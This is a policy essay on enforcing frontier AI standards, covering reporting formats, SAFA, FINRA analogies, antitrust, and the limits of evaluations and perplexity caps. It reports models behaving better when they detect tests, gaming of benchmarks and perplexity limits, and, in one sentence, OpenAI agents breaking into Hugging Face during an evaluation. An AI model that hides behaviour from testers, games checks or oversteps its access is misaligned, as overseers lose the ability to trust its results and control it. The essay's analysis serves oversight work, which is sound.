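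The proposal combines a reporting form with two other measures. Developers would set up disclosure programmes that cover more than security flaws and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone who might need it, since a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on its rivals' models.

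Outside researchers have more to gain from reporting than developers do. A researcher gets credit for finding a flaw, and the main risks are a lawsuit or a suspended account, which the developer can remove by promising not to sue or suspend people for reporting. A standard form could therefore spread among researchers fairly easily, although companies would still have to accept reports about their own products and act on them.

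A coordination centre could have helped in the wiki case. The researchers gave their findings to Reuters, and OpenAI complained that it couldn't see them before publication. A centre could have passed the report to OpenAI, agreed a period of notice and warned other developers to check their own agents. It could not have helped in this way with the 27 altered summaries, because only OpenAI could have found them.

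## How a voluntary format becomes an obligation

OpenAI set its own deadlines for publishing misalignment incidents, and it could drop them without paying a fine. A voluntary format becomes an obligation when ignoring it, or filling it in misleadingly, has consequences for a developer. This can happen even if the format stays the same. A law may refer to it, customers may insist on it, an industry body may discipline members who ignore it, or a government may ask for it in a way that companies don't dare refuse.

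The penalty condition requires the expected penalty for a breach to be at least as large as the gain from it. The four routes differ in who detects a breach and what the developer then loses.

| Route | Who detects a breach | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|
| A law refers to the standard | A regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | A fine, or the expense of proving compliance another way |
| Customers, insurers or certifiers require it | An assessor, often paid by the developer | A contract, insurance cover or a certificate |
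| An industry body disciplines its members | The body's own examiners, or rivals who complain | A fine, suspension or expulsion |
| A government makes a request that is hard to refuse | Officials with early access to the model | A delayed or withdrawn product |

### A law that refers to a standard

The European Union often gives standards legal weight without making them compulsory. A law sets out what a product must achieve, and the European Commission asks bodies such as CEN and CENELEC to write standards for achieving it. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. A company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't.

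A company may use its own method instead, but then it has to show that the method satisfies the law. Suppose following the standard costs Alder €300,000, while defending its own method would cost €800,000 in tests and legal advice. Alder saves €500,000 by following the standard, whatever Birch does. A standard with this kind of legal backing can spread even if no company benefits from using the same method as others.

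The AI Act offers the presumption both for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and for general-purpose models. In 2023 the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, but the committees missed that deadline. The legal duties for those systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, largely because companies would otherwise have had to comply before the standards existed.

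The 2023 request did not cover general-purpose models, so frontier developers rely on the EU code of practice. The Act lets them use the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard covers their duties. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but a company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance to the AI Office in some other way.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, test models itself and fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The presumption of conformity gives a company a reason to use the right format, but whether it reports candidly depends on these powers and on whether the AI Office uses them.

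### Customers, insurers and certifiers

Shops follow the payment-card security rules because their contracts require it. Companies that buy AI could likewise refuse any model that lacks a certificate from an outside assessor.

The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found, launched in June 2026 and plans to supply the criteria that such assessors would use. OpenAI describes the foundation's aim as making safety practices "interoperable across organizations, jurisdictions, and the supply chain". A hospital that buys software built on Alder-3 could then accept one assessment of Alder instead of sending questionnaires to both Alder and the software company. If 200 large customers each send Alder a questionnaire every year, and each costs $5,000 in staff time to answer, a certificate that replaces them all would save Alder $1 million a year in staff time.

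That saving gives developers a reason to want a certificate but doesn't oblige them to get one. Birch can skip the assessment and lose only the customers who insist on a certificate. Few customers will insist while only one or two suppliers are certified, because doing so would rule out most of their options. Certification therefore has its own tipping point, which depends on buyers as well as developers.

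A further weakness is that assessors have an incentive to pass their clients, because a client that fails may hire another assessor. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators with the banks and other issuers that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

Insurers have a better reason to look closely, because they pay when something goes wrong. If a hidden weakness adds $5 million to the claims an insurer expects, a $1 million audit with an even chance of finding it is worth buying. The insurer can also refuse to pay a developer that misled it when taking out the policy. But like other duties to disclose, this can discourage the developer from looking for weaknesses.

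### How FINRA disciplines brokers

An industry body can write rules for its members and punish those who break them. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers in the United States. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit funded by members' fees. It writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses professionals and settles disputes.

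A private club could do most of that, but FINRA is also backed by a law that bars nearly all brokerage firms from dealing with the public unless they join. FINRA can demand a member's records, question its staff, and expel a firm that refuses. Expulsion usually puts the firm out of business, so even a large fine is cheaper than leaving.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, hears appeals from members, and can sanction FINRA for failing to enforce its own rules. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel the brokerage Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

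Even with both of these supports, FINRA has many critics. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it didn't apply the label to any firm in the first year, although a consultancy that advises securities lawyers identified at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect.

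### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, where heads of government met the leaders of AI companies, Demis Hassabis called for a US-led standards body. His detailed plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, followed on 14 July. It proposed a body modelled on FINRA and funded mostly by industry, with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. The body would set benchmark thresholds, and models that exceeded them would be classed as "Frontier-class". Developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them would become a condition of releasing a frontier model in the US.

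The body would also encourage developers to publish model cards, protect their systems and vet key staff. If the dangers grew, it could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) highlights this power.

The plan attracted unusually broad support. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and that both Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former Trump administration AI adviser who generally opposes regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted something stronger. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), his model was the Federal Aviation Administration, and from its first day the new agency would have had the power to block a release.

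The White House considered a version that the SEC would supervise, and officials drafted an executive order. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push ahead with an AI safety organisation* (Li, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the negotiations, reports that the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) says that Zuckerberg reportedly also advised President Trump against it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

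The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were in discussions before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the discussions three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

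Li lists four planned functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors

The authority could probably agree on a common incident form within months, since all three companies already publish some kind of report and would save work by using the same form. Getting them to keep their safety commitments would be harder, because each would benefit from being judged leniently.

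The working group hasn't decided whether the authority should run tests itself. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, already does some of this work, but several members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up. The group has also discussed possible leaders for the authority, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, is one possible scientific adviser. METR evaluates these companies' models, so Barnes would presumably have to keep that work separate from any role in accrediting auditors. The group had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

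Meta and many open-source developers will probably fall outside the first round of assessments. They could come under the authority's standards later if their models reach its thresholds, but nobody has settled who may join or on what terms. The companies already have the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft for a similar purpose. A person who had worked with the forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new organisations to answer public concern, without solving the underlying problem.

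By 5 December the three companies had not announced a launch, but two of them were publicly discussing what a common standard might contain. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman offered a starting point for shared safety standards that included limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure OpenAI had suggested and offered to collaborate, but warned that developers could easily game the measure. A limit on capability would be an especially demanding obligation standard, because a lab that exceeded it alone could gain an enormous advantage.

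### When members can resign

Stan (2026) observes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan doesn't yet specify any enforcement powers. It could include fines, but without a law like the one behind FINRA, a member could resign and refuse to pay them.

Let *M* be the value of membership to a company. A company that is free to leave won't pay more than *M* to stay, so the penalty that counts is the smaller of the official fine *F* and *M*. The penalty condition becomes

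*p* × min(*F*, *M*) ≥ *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection and *G* the gain from the breach. Suppose that Alder would gain $10 million by hiding a failed test, the authority's maximum fine is $500 million, and membership brings Alder $40 million in contracts with customers who insist on it. The fine looks severe, but Alder would resign before paying it. The authority therefore has to catch at least 25% of breaches to deter Alder, and raising the fine to $1 billion would change nothing.

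If US law required membership, Alder would lose its American business by leaving. That business is worth far more than $500 million, so Alder would pay the whole fine rather than leave, and a 2% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. If membership were voluntary and worth less than $10 million to Alder, even certain detection would not deter it.

The value of membership depends partly on who else belongs. Customers have little reason to insist on membership if they can get an equally good model from a non-member such as Meta or a Chinese developer. A large rival's absence therefore makes membership less valuable, even if the rival behaves well. The authority also has a reason to avoid harsh decisions against its biggest members, because their departure would reduce the value of membership for everyone who stayed.

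The founders could make leaving more expensive. Each could deposit $100 million under a court-enforceable contract and forfeit it for a serious breach. Alder would then have $140 million at stake, and the required chance of detection would fall from 25% to about 7%. The authority could also publish its findings before a member had time to resign. These steps need no new law, but companies would have to accept the authority's power over them before knowing how it will be used.

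Detection would remain difficult without guaranteed access to company records. FINRA doesn't have to negotiate for a broker's records each time it opens a case, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that AI evaluators now get access at each company's discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. They propose tying several years of funding to several years of access, including access to models that a company uses only internally, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either one.

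Under these conditions, the authority's first ruling against one of its founders will be better evidence of its strength than its launch. If Google, OpenAI or Anthropic delayed a valuable model on the authority's orders, without legal or customer pressure to comply, the thesis that such standards need outside enforcement would look much weaker.

### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts usually judge technical standards by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. They are much stricter about agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output. A shared date format for incident reports is therefore unlikely to cause legal problems, but a joint promise to release fewer or weaker models might.

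On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers will need to show more than public support for the same idea, which isn't by itself an agreement. Still, companies' lawyers may now hesitate over any joint plan that affects when models are released.

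Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman thought safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for common formats, which are low-risk. A company considering agreeing with other companies to limit its products faces more risk, because guidance doesn't stop private customers from suing.

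Supervision by a public agency gives force to an industry body's decisions, and it can also protect the body from antitrust claims. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for making its members cut their private telephone connections to an outside broker without giving the broker a hearing. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In 1975 the Court allowed the exchange to fix its members' commissions, which would normally be illegal, because Congress had given the SEC authority over commission rates. The planned authority would not have this protection from antitrust claims when it punished its members or, perhaps, persuaded customers to avoid outsiders.

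Antitrust law therefore interferes least with standards that developers would adopt without much pressure, and most with the collective penalties needed to get them to adopt harder ones.

### Who can afford the rules?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reports that he accepts the need for AI rules but objects to who is writing them.

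Large companies can gain from rules that are expensive to follow. If complying costs $30 million a year, Alder, with a turnover of $20 billion, spends 0.15% of it, while a developer with a turnover of $100 million spends 30%. If the smaller company closes and Alder picks up customers worth $50 million a year in profit, Alder comes out $20 million a year ahead. Alder would then have a reason to support the rule even if it made nobody safer.

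Companies have captured standards in this way before. In 1980 a committee of the US National Fire Protection Association was ready to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring in the National Electrical Code. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change at its annual meeting, where the change failed by 394 votes to 390. The code was voluntary, but many states and cities had adopted it as law, so the vote kept plastic pipes out of much of the market. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law.

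Hassabis's plan would partly address this objection by exempting models from start-ups and universities unless they reached the frontier thresholds. OpenAI also wants safety rules to apply only to a handful of well-resourced labs. But whoever chooses the benchmarks would decide when a model loses the exemption. A small company's model would lose it on becoming good enough to compete with the leading labs, which is when those labs have the strongest motive to hold the company back.

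Hassabis expects developers to deal with critical weaknesses found after release, which is harder with open models. Google can update a model on its own servers, but a company that has let thousands of people download a model can't repair or recall their copies. A duty worded the same for everyone could be impossible for open-source developers to meet, and they may have no say when the companies write it.

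For now the authority looks more likely to burden its founders than its critics, since Meta and most open-source developers would be outside it. The danger would come later, if the government required every developer selling in the US to follow rules that three companies had written for themselves. Nguyen and colleagues would guard against this by paying for the standards entirely with money from outside the industry. AI companies would fund only the shared testing tools, and independent institutions would run the evaluations. This division is sensible, but Nguyen and colleagues don't identify who would provide the outside money.

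### Requests that are hard to refuse

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

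Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. The incentives fit that description, because a developer may legally refuse to share a model but has seen a rival lose 19 days of sales on its best products. If Alder earns $50 million a day from its leading model, a similar order would cost it $950 million. Even a 5% chance of such an order would mean an expected loss of $47.5 million, which would outweigh $40 million in costs from sharing the model early.

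This route has by far the largest penalty of the four, and officials who can test a model directly don't have to rely on what its developer reports. But companies can't easily follow an unpublished rule, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The threat may make developers cooperate without making their records more alike, since each can privately negotiate what to hand over, and customers and other governments learn nothing from those negotiations.

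A government can also withdraw such pressure as quickly as it applied it. A US administration can stop asking, whereas the EU has to change a law to drop a legal duty.

### How much should be enforceable, and when?

Most critics of the industry's plans object to leaving them voluntary. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted independent audits and a precise plan for making the system mandatory. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thinks self-regulation can't work because the conflicts of interest are unavoidable. Hassabis did propose making the tests compulsory once they had been shown to work. But the essay sets no date and doesn't specify who would decide that the tests were ready, and the September version of the plan dropped government oversight.

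Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) makes the fullest case for enforcement. It proposes that the G7 accept the companies' offer of common standards, bring governments and civil society into the process, and extend the standards from technical matters to how companies behave. It argues that "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". That is too sweeping, since companies follow MCP and many ISO standards voluntarily, but the warning is fair for rules that companies would gain by breaking.

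Brookings offers two models from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. FATF's recommendations aren't a treaty, and it can't fine a country. Teams of experts from other countries review whether each country has the recommended laws and, since 2013, whether those laws work in practice. FATF then publishes lists of countries with serious failings. Banks elsewhere examine transactions with those countries more closely or refuse them, so a poor review can make it harder for a whole economy to trade and borrow.

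A country can't satisfy the reviewers merely by passing the recommended laws, which directly addresses the gap between form and content. An AI version would need reviewers who could examine companies from the inside. It would also need others to do what the banks do, perhaps cloud providers or large customers that would stop dealing with a listed developer.

The other model is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for how much capital banks should hold against losses. Central bankers founded it in 1974, although Brookings credits the G7 with creating it after the 2008 crisis. That crisis led to the committee's third set of standards, Basel III. The committee has no legal power over banks, so each country writes the standards into its own rules. National supervisors, who can inspect a bank's books, enforce them.

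Because nobody enforces Basel III against governments, they can adopt it late. The agreed start date for its final part was January 2023, but American regulators didn't even propose their version until July of that year. A government whose own companies lead in AI would be similarly tempted to delay.

OpenAI's proposal of 21 September resembles Basel more than FINRA. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* asked the United States to lead an international standards effort through CAISI and the network of government AI institutes. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026) lists three subjects: how much of a company's AI research is automated, which automated work should trigger human review, and how to classify and report incidents on a common severity scale. The standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements",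 and each government would decide whether to write them into law.

Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). It also backed a California bill on standards for AI auditors and wrote that industry standards should complement federal rules without replacing them. The two positions are compatible if experts write a voluntary international standard and national laws then refer to it, as EU law does. They also leave OpenAI well placed, because its rivals will face the same duties if governments act, and it has committed itself to little if they don't.

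Others doubt that anyone knows enough yet to write rules worth enforcing. The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners abroad have so far agreed on best practice for evaluations and left formal standards for later. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says the aim is to support "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI". *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, which compares international standards with frontier developers' own safety frameworks, supports this caution. It finds that the formal standards are often abstract, weren't designed for frontier AI, and don't keep up with the technology. If a law required today's tests, companies could have to keep running them long after the tests stopped being informative.

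Best practice has the opposite weakness, which is that nobody checks whether companies follow it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than its score on a given day. They would also have any new body admit that confidence in its early evaluations is only provisional.

The choice is less stark for reporting than for testing. Experts may need years to agree on how to measure whether a model will deceive its users, but a regulator doesn't need that agreement to punish a company that reports passing a test it failed. California's SB 53 already prohibits false and materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk while letting developers choose their own tests. Governments could enforce honest reporting now, using whatever formats developers already share, and require particular tests only once evaluators trust the results.

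## Where the comparison with road rules and technical standards fails

Regulators can punish a false report before experts agree on the right tests. But customers who want to compare two models need results from the same tests, and it is tempting to expect common tests to spread as plugs and file formats did. That expectation rests on an analogy. The side of the road and the shape of a plug last with little punishment, so common AI evaluations should last too, provided that all of them share these features:

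1. The parties care little which rule they choose.
2. Everyone can see a breach at once.
3. A breach hurts the party that commits it.
4. The thing standardised changes more slowly than people reach agreement.
5. People agree on what they are measuring.
6. The thing measured does not react to the test.
7. The result carries no penalty.

The last four also affect whether a common test is worth having, because every developer could keep using a test whose results were no longer informative.

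| Premise | Side of the road | Plug or file format | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties care little which rule they choose | True, apart from the cost of changing | Partly true | False if a test favours one model |
| A breach is visible | True | True of fit, false of safety | Usually false |
| A breach hurts whoever commits it | True | True of fit, false of safety | Often false |
| Slow change | True | Mostly true | False of most tests |
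| Agreement on what to measure | Nothing to measure | True | Often false |
| No reaction to the test | True | True | False |
| No penalty for the result | True | True of fit, false of safety | False when a result can delay a release |

### Choosing a rule and breaking it

AI developers care about more than the cost of changing standards, because a test can make one company's model look better than another's. With road rules, few people mind which side they drive on until someone proposes a change, as Sweden's 1955 referendum showed. Similarly, the IEC published a design for a universal household plug in 1986, but only Brazil and South Africa have adopted it widely, Brazil in a modified form. Other countries would have had to replace millions of sockets.

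Driving on the wrong side of the road is obvious and endangers the driver. A plug with pins in the wrong place won't fit, so its maker can't sell it. But a plug with the right pins and too little insulation fits every socket, and its maker saves money while the buyer risks a fire. Britain therefore requires safety approval for household plugs by law.

AI evaluations are more like a plug's insulation than its pins, because a selective report can look complete, and it helps the company that wrote it. Even an evaluator with inside access may be unable to show readers its evidence, as with METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic.

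### Slow committees and fast models

ISO usually takes about three years to turn a proposal into a published standard. The European committees writing standards for the AI Act had about two years and missed their deadline.

Three years is fast enough for household plugs, since British homes still use a design from 1947. It is sometimes too slow for electronics. In 2009 phone makers agreed with the European Commission to use micro-USB chargers, but the EU law that made a common charger compulsory in December 2024 specified USB-C.

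AI tests go out of date faster still. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, came out in 2020. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Guessing gives 25%, and because some questions contain errors, a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. GPT-3 had covered 28% of the range between those limits, GPT-4 90% and GPT-4.1 96%. AI companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. A committee that had started to standardise the test in 2023 would have finished in about 2026, when the test could measure almost no further improvement.

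The pace is also hard to predict. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two before. METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI agents complete half the time, measured by how long experts need for them. That length was doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026, according to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026). If a committee spent three years writing a standard around one-hour tasks and the trend continued, the length would double ten times, to about 1,000 hours.

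Legal thresholds can become outdated just as quickly. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations had applied for less than a year by December, when Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released in 2026 fell below it, including some that advanced the frontier (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Anthropic is still a frontier developer if any of its models exceeds the threshold, but the threshold no longer reliably separates the most capable models from the rest.

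Some recent tests remain hard. Cornelißen reports that on SWE-CoWork, a programming test from November 2026, the best agents passed nearly two-thirds of individual checks but fully solved only 8 of 101 tasks. A committee could adopt a test like that today but would have little idea how long it would stay hard.

### What does a score measure?

Plug makers agree on what a millimetre is, but AI developers, customers and regulators may mean quite different things by "safe" or "fair". A test score given as a precise percentage can hide that disagreement.

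*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that AI companies borrow the authority of formal standards for their benchmarks. The paper draws three features of a standard from NIST's definition: it is technical, it rests on consensus, and it gets its legitimacy from subject experts, often through a recognised body. A company can create a benchmark without such consensus, then use the results both to advertise its model and as evidence to legislators about whether the industry needs regulation.

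Abdu and Jacobs call this conflation the "standards metaphor". Their main concern is that it moves decisions from regulators to evaluations, and from specialists in fields such as civil rights and consumer protection to AI experts. For example, Hugging Face's safety leaderboard lets users tick boxes for "Ethics" and "Fairness". Somebody had to decide what an ethical answer was, but users see only a score. Similarly, GPT-4's bar exam pass didn't show that it could do a lawyer's job.

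The argument applies better to individual benchmarks than to guidance on running them. The AI institutes' best-practice document is technical, and government experts from several countries agreed on it. But it leaves open which tests and thresholds to use, and those choices involve most of the political judgement that worries Abdu and Jacobs. A company that calls its preferred test an "industry standard" still overstates how much agreement exists.

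### Tests that change what they measure

A plug keeps the same shape when an inspector measures it, but an AI model's behaviour can change because developers train it towards a test or because the model detects that it is being tested.

Suppose Alder-3 can solve 50% of a certain kind of problem and Birch's model can solve 55%. If Alder's training data included 30 of the test's 100 questions and Alder-3 memorised the answers, it would score about 30 + 0.5 × 70 = 65, ten points ahead of the better model. This could happen without Alder intending it, because public test questions spread across the web, where developers collect training data.

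A developer can also raise a score without using any of the test questions. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) describes experiments in which models did better on a benchmark when the mix of words in their training data was closer to the benchmark's. Training on similar material may teach a model something useful, but the score then overstates how well the model would handle unfamiliar problems. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people make it a target.

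Models that recognise tests cause a different problem. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it thought someone was testing it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that models will become even more aware of evaluations and that current methods of checking their alignment will become less reliable.

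A model's ability to recognise tests can reverse a safety ranking. Suppose Alder-3 misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. It will then misbehave in 2% of tests. Birch's model recognises no tests and misbehaves in 4% of tasks, whether in tests or in use. The common test makes Alder-3 look half as likely to misbehave as Birch's model, although in use it is two and a half times as likely to. Testers can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Nobody knows how much test recognition distorts published results.

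Tests can also have effects outside the laboratory, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

An AI developer may have to delay a valuable model because of a test result, which gives it a reason to exploit any weakness in the test. Drivers have no similar incentive because they don't receive a score for keeping left. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began arguing publicly about whether any single measure could support this kind of limit on releasing a model.

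OpenAI's candidate was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A model works through the sentence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose it gives "really" 20%, "like" 50% and "chocolate" 10%. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

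(−ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 − ln 0.1)/3 ≈ 1.54

The perplexity is *e*^1.54, or about 4.6. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 4.6 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. If the model had given "chocolate" 40%, its log-perplexity would have been 1.07 and its perplexity 2.9.

Developers measure this on text that the model has not seen. They measure it after pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

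On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's results on a private set of its own computer code. The table combines Cornelißen's figures with the corresponding perplexities.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
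| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further major advances, not yet known |

Pachocki argues that tests of particular tasks soon become too easy, while perplexity has remained a consistent measure for years and has fallen as new abilities appeared. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that perplexity has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks became obsolete. Pachocki therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

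Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken 2.7 years, about as long as ISO takes to write a standard. At the later rate, it would take less than five months. The acceleration could partly reflect the small amount of code OpenAI used for the measurement, although *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) doubts that this explains it.

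Pachocki acknowledged several weaknesses in the measure. Each company measures perplexity on its own data, the number doesn't show what a model can do, and it misses improvements made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that when Altman and Brockman endorsed the measure, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

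### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own curve on 4 December, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The clearest problem with a limit on loss is that loss doesn't reflect what models learn through reinforcement learning. Faisal reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had log-perplexities of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a lower log-perplexity, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule against models with log-perplexities below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

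Kaplan also thinks a limit would be easy to game. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be very capable, but a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite.

An auditor would notice that trick, but a developer could use a subtler one. Suppose the lowest permitted log-perplexity is 0.75 and Alder's model is at 0.70. If Alder makes one correct token in every hundred about 150 times less likely, each of those tokens adds about 5 to the total, since ln 150 ≈ 5. The average rises by 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, to the limit. At OpenAI's recent rate, Alder has hidden nearly four months of progress while making the model only slightly less useful.

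Auditors could inspect the training code and data for tricks like this, though Larsen and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what counts as gaming. For instance, a company might have an honest reason to change how it divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

Kaplan's remaining objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks with rewards). *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

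The choice of units also raises a fairness problem. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose each company's model has a total loss of 6 on the same passage, so that both predict it equally well. If OpenAI's model divides the passage into four tokens and Anthropic's into six, their log-perplexities are 6/4 = 1.5 and 6/6 = 1.0, and Anthropic would reach any fixed limit sooner. *The weighted perplexity benchmark* describes a correction that divides both totals by the same number of tokens. OpenAI employees quickly agreed that an adjustment was possible, but a company that didn't understand the arithmetic could have accepted a limit that favoured its rival.

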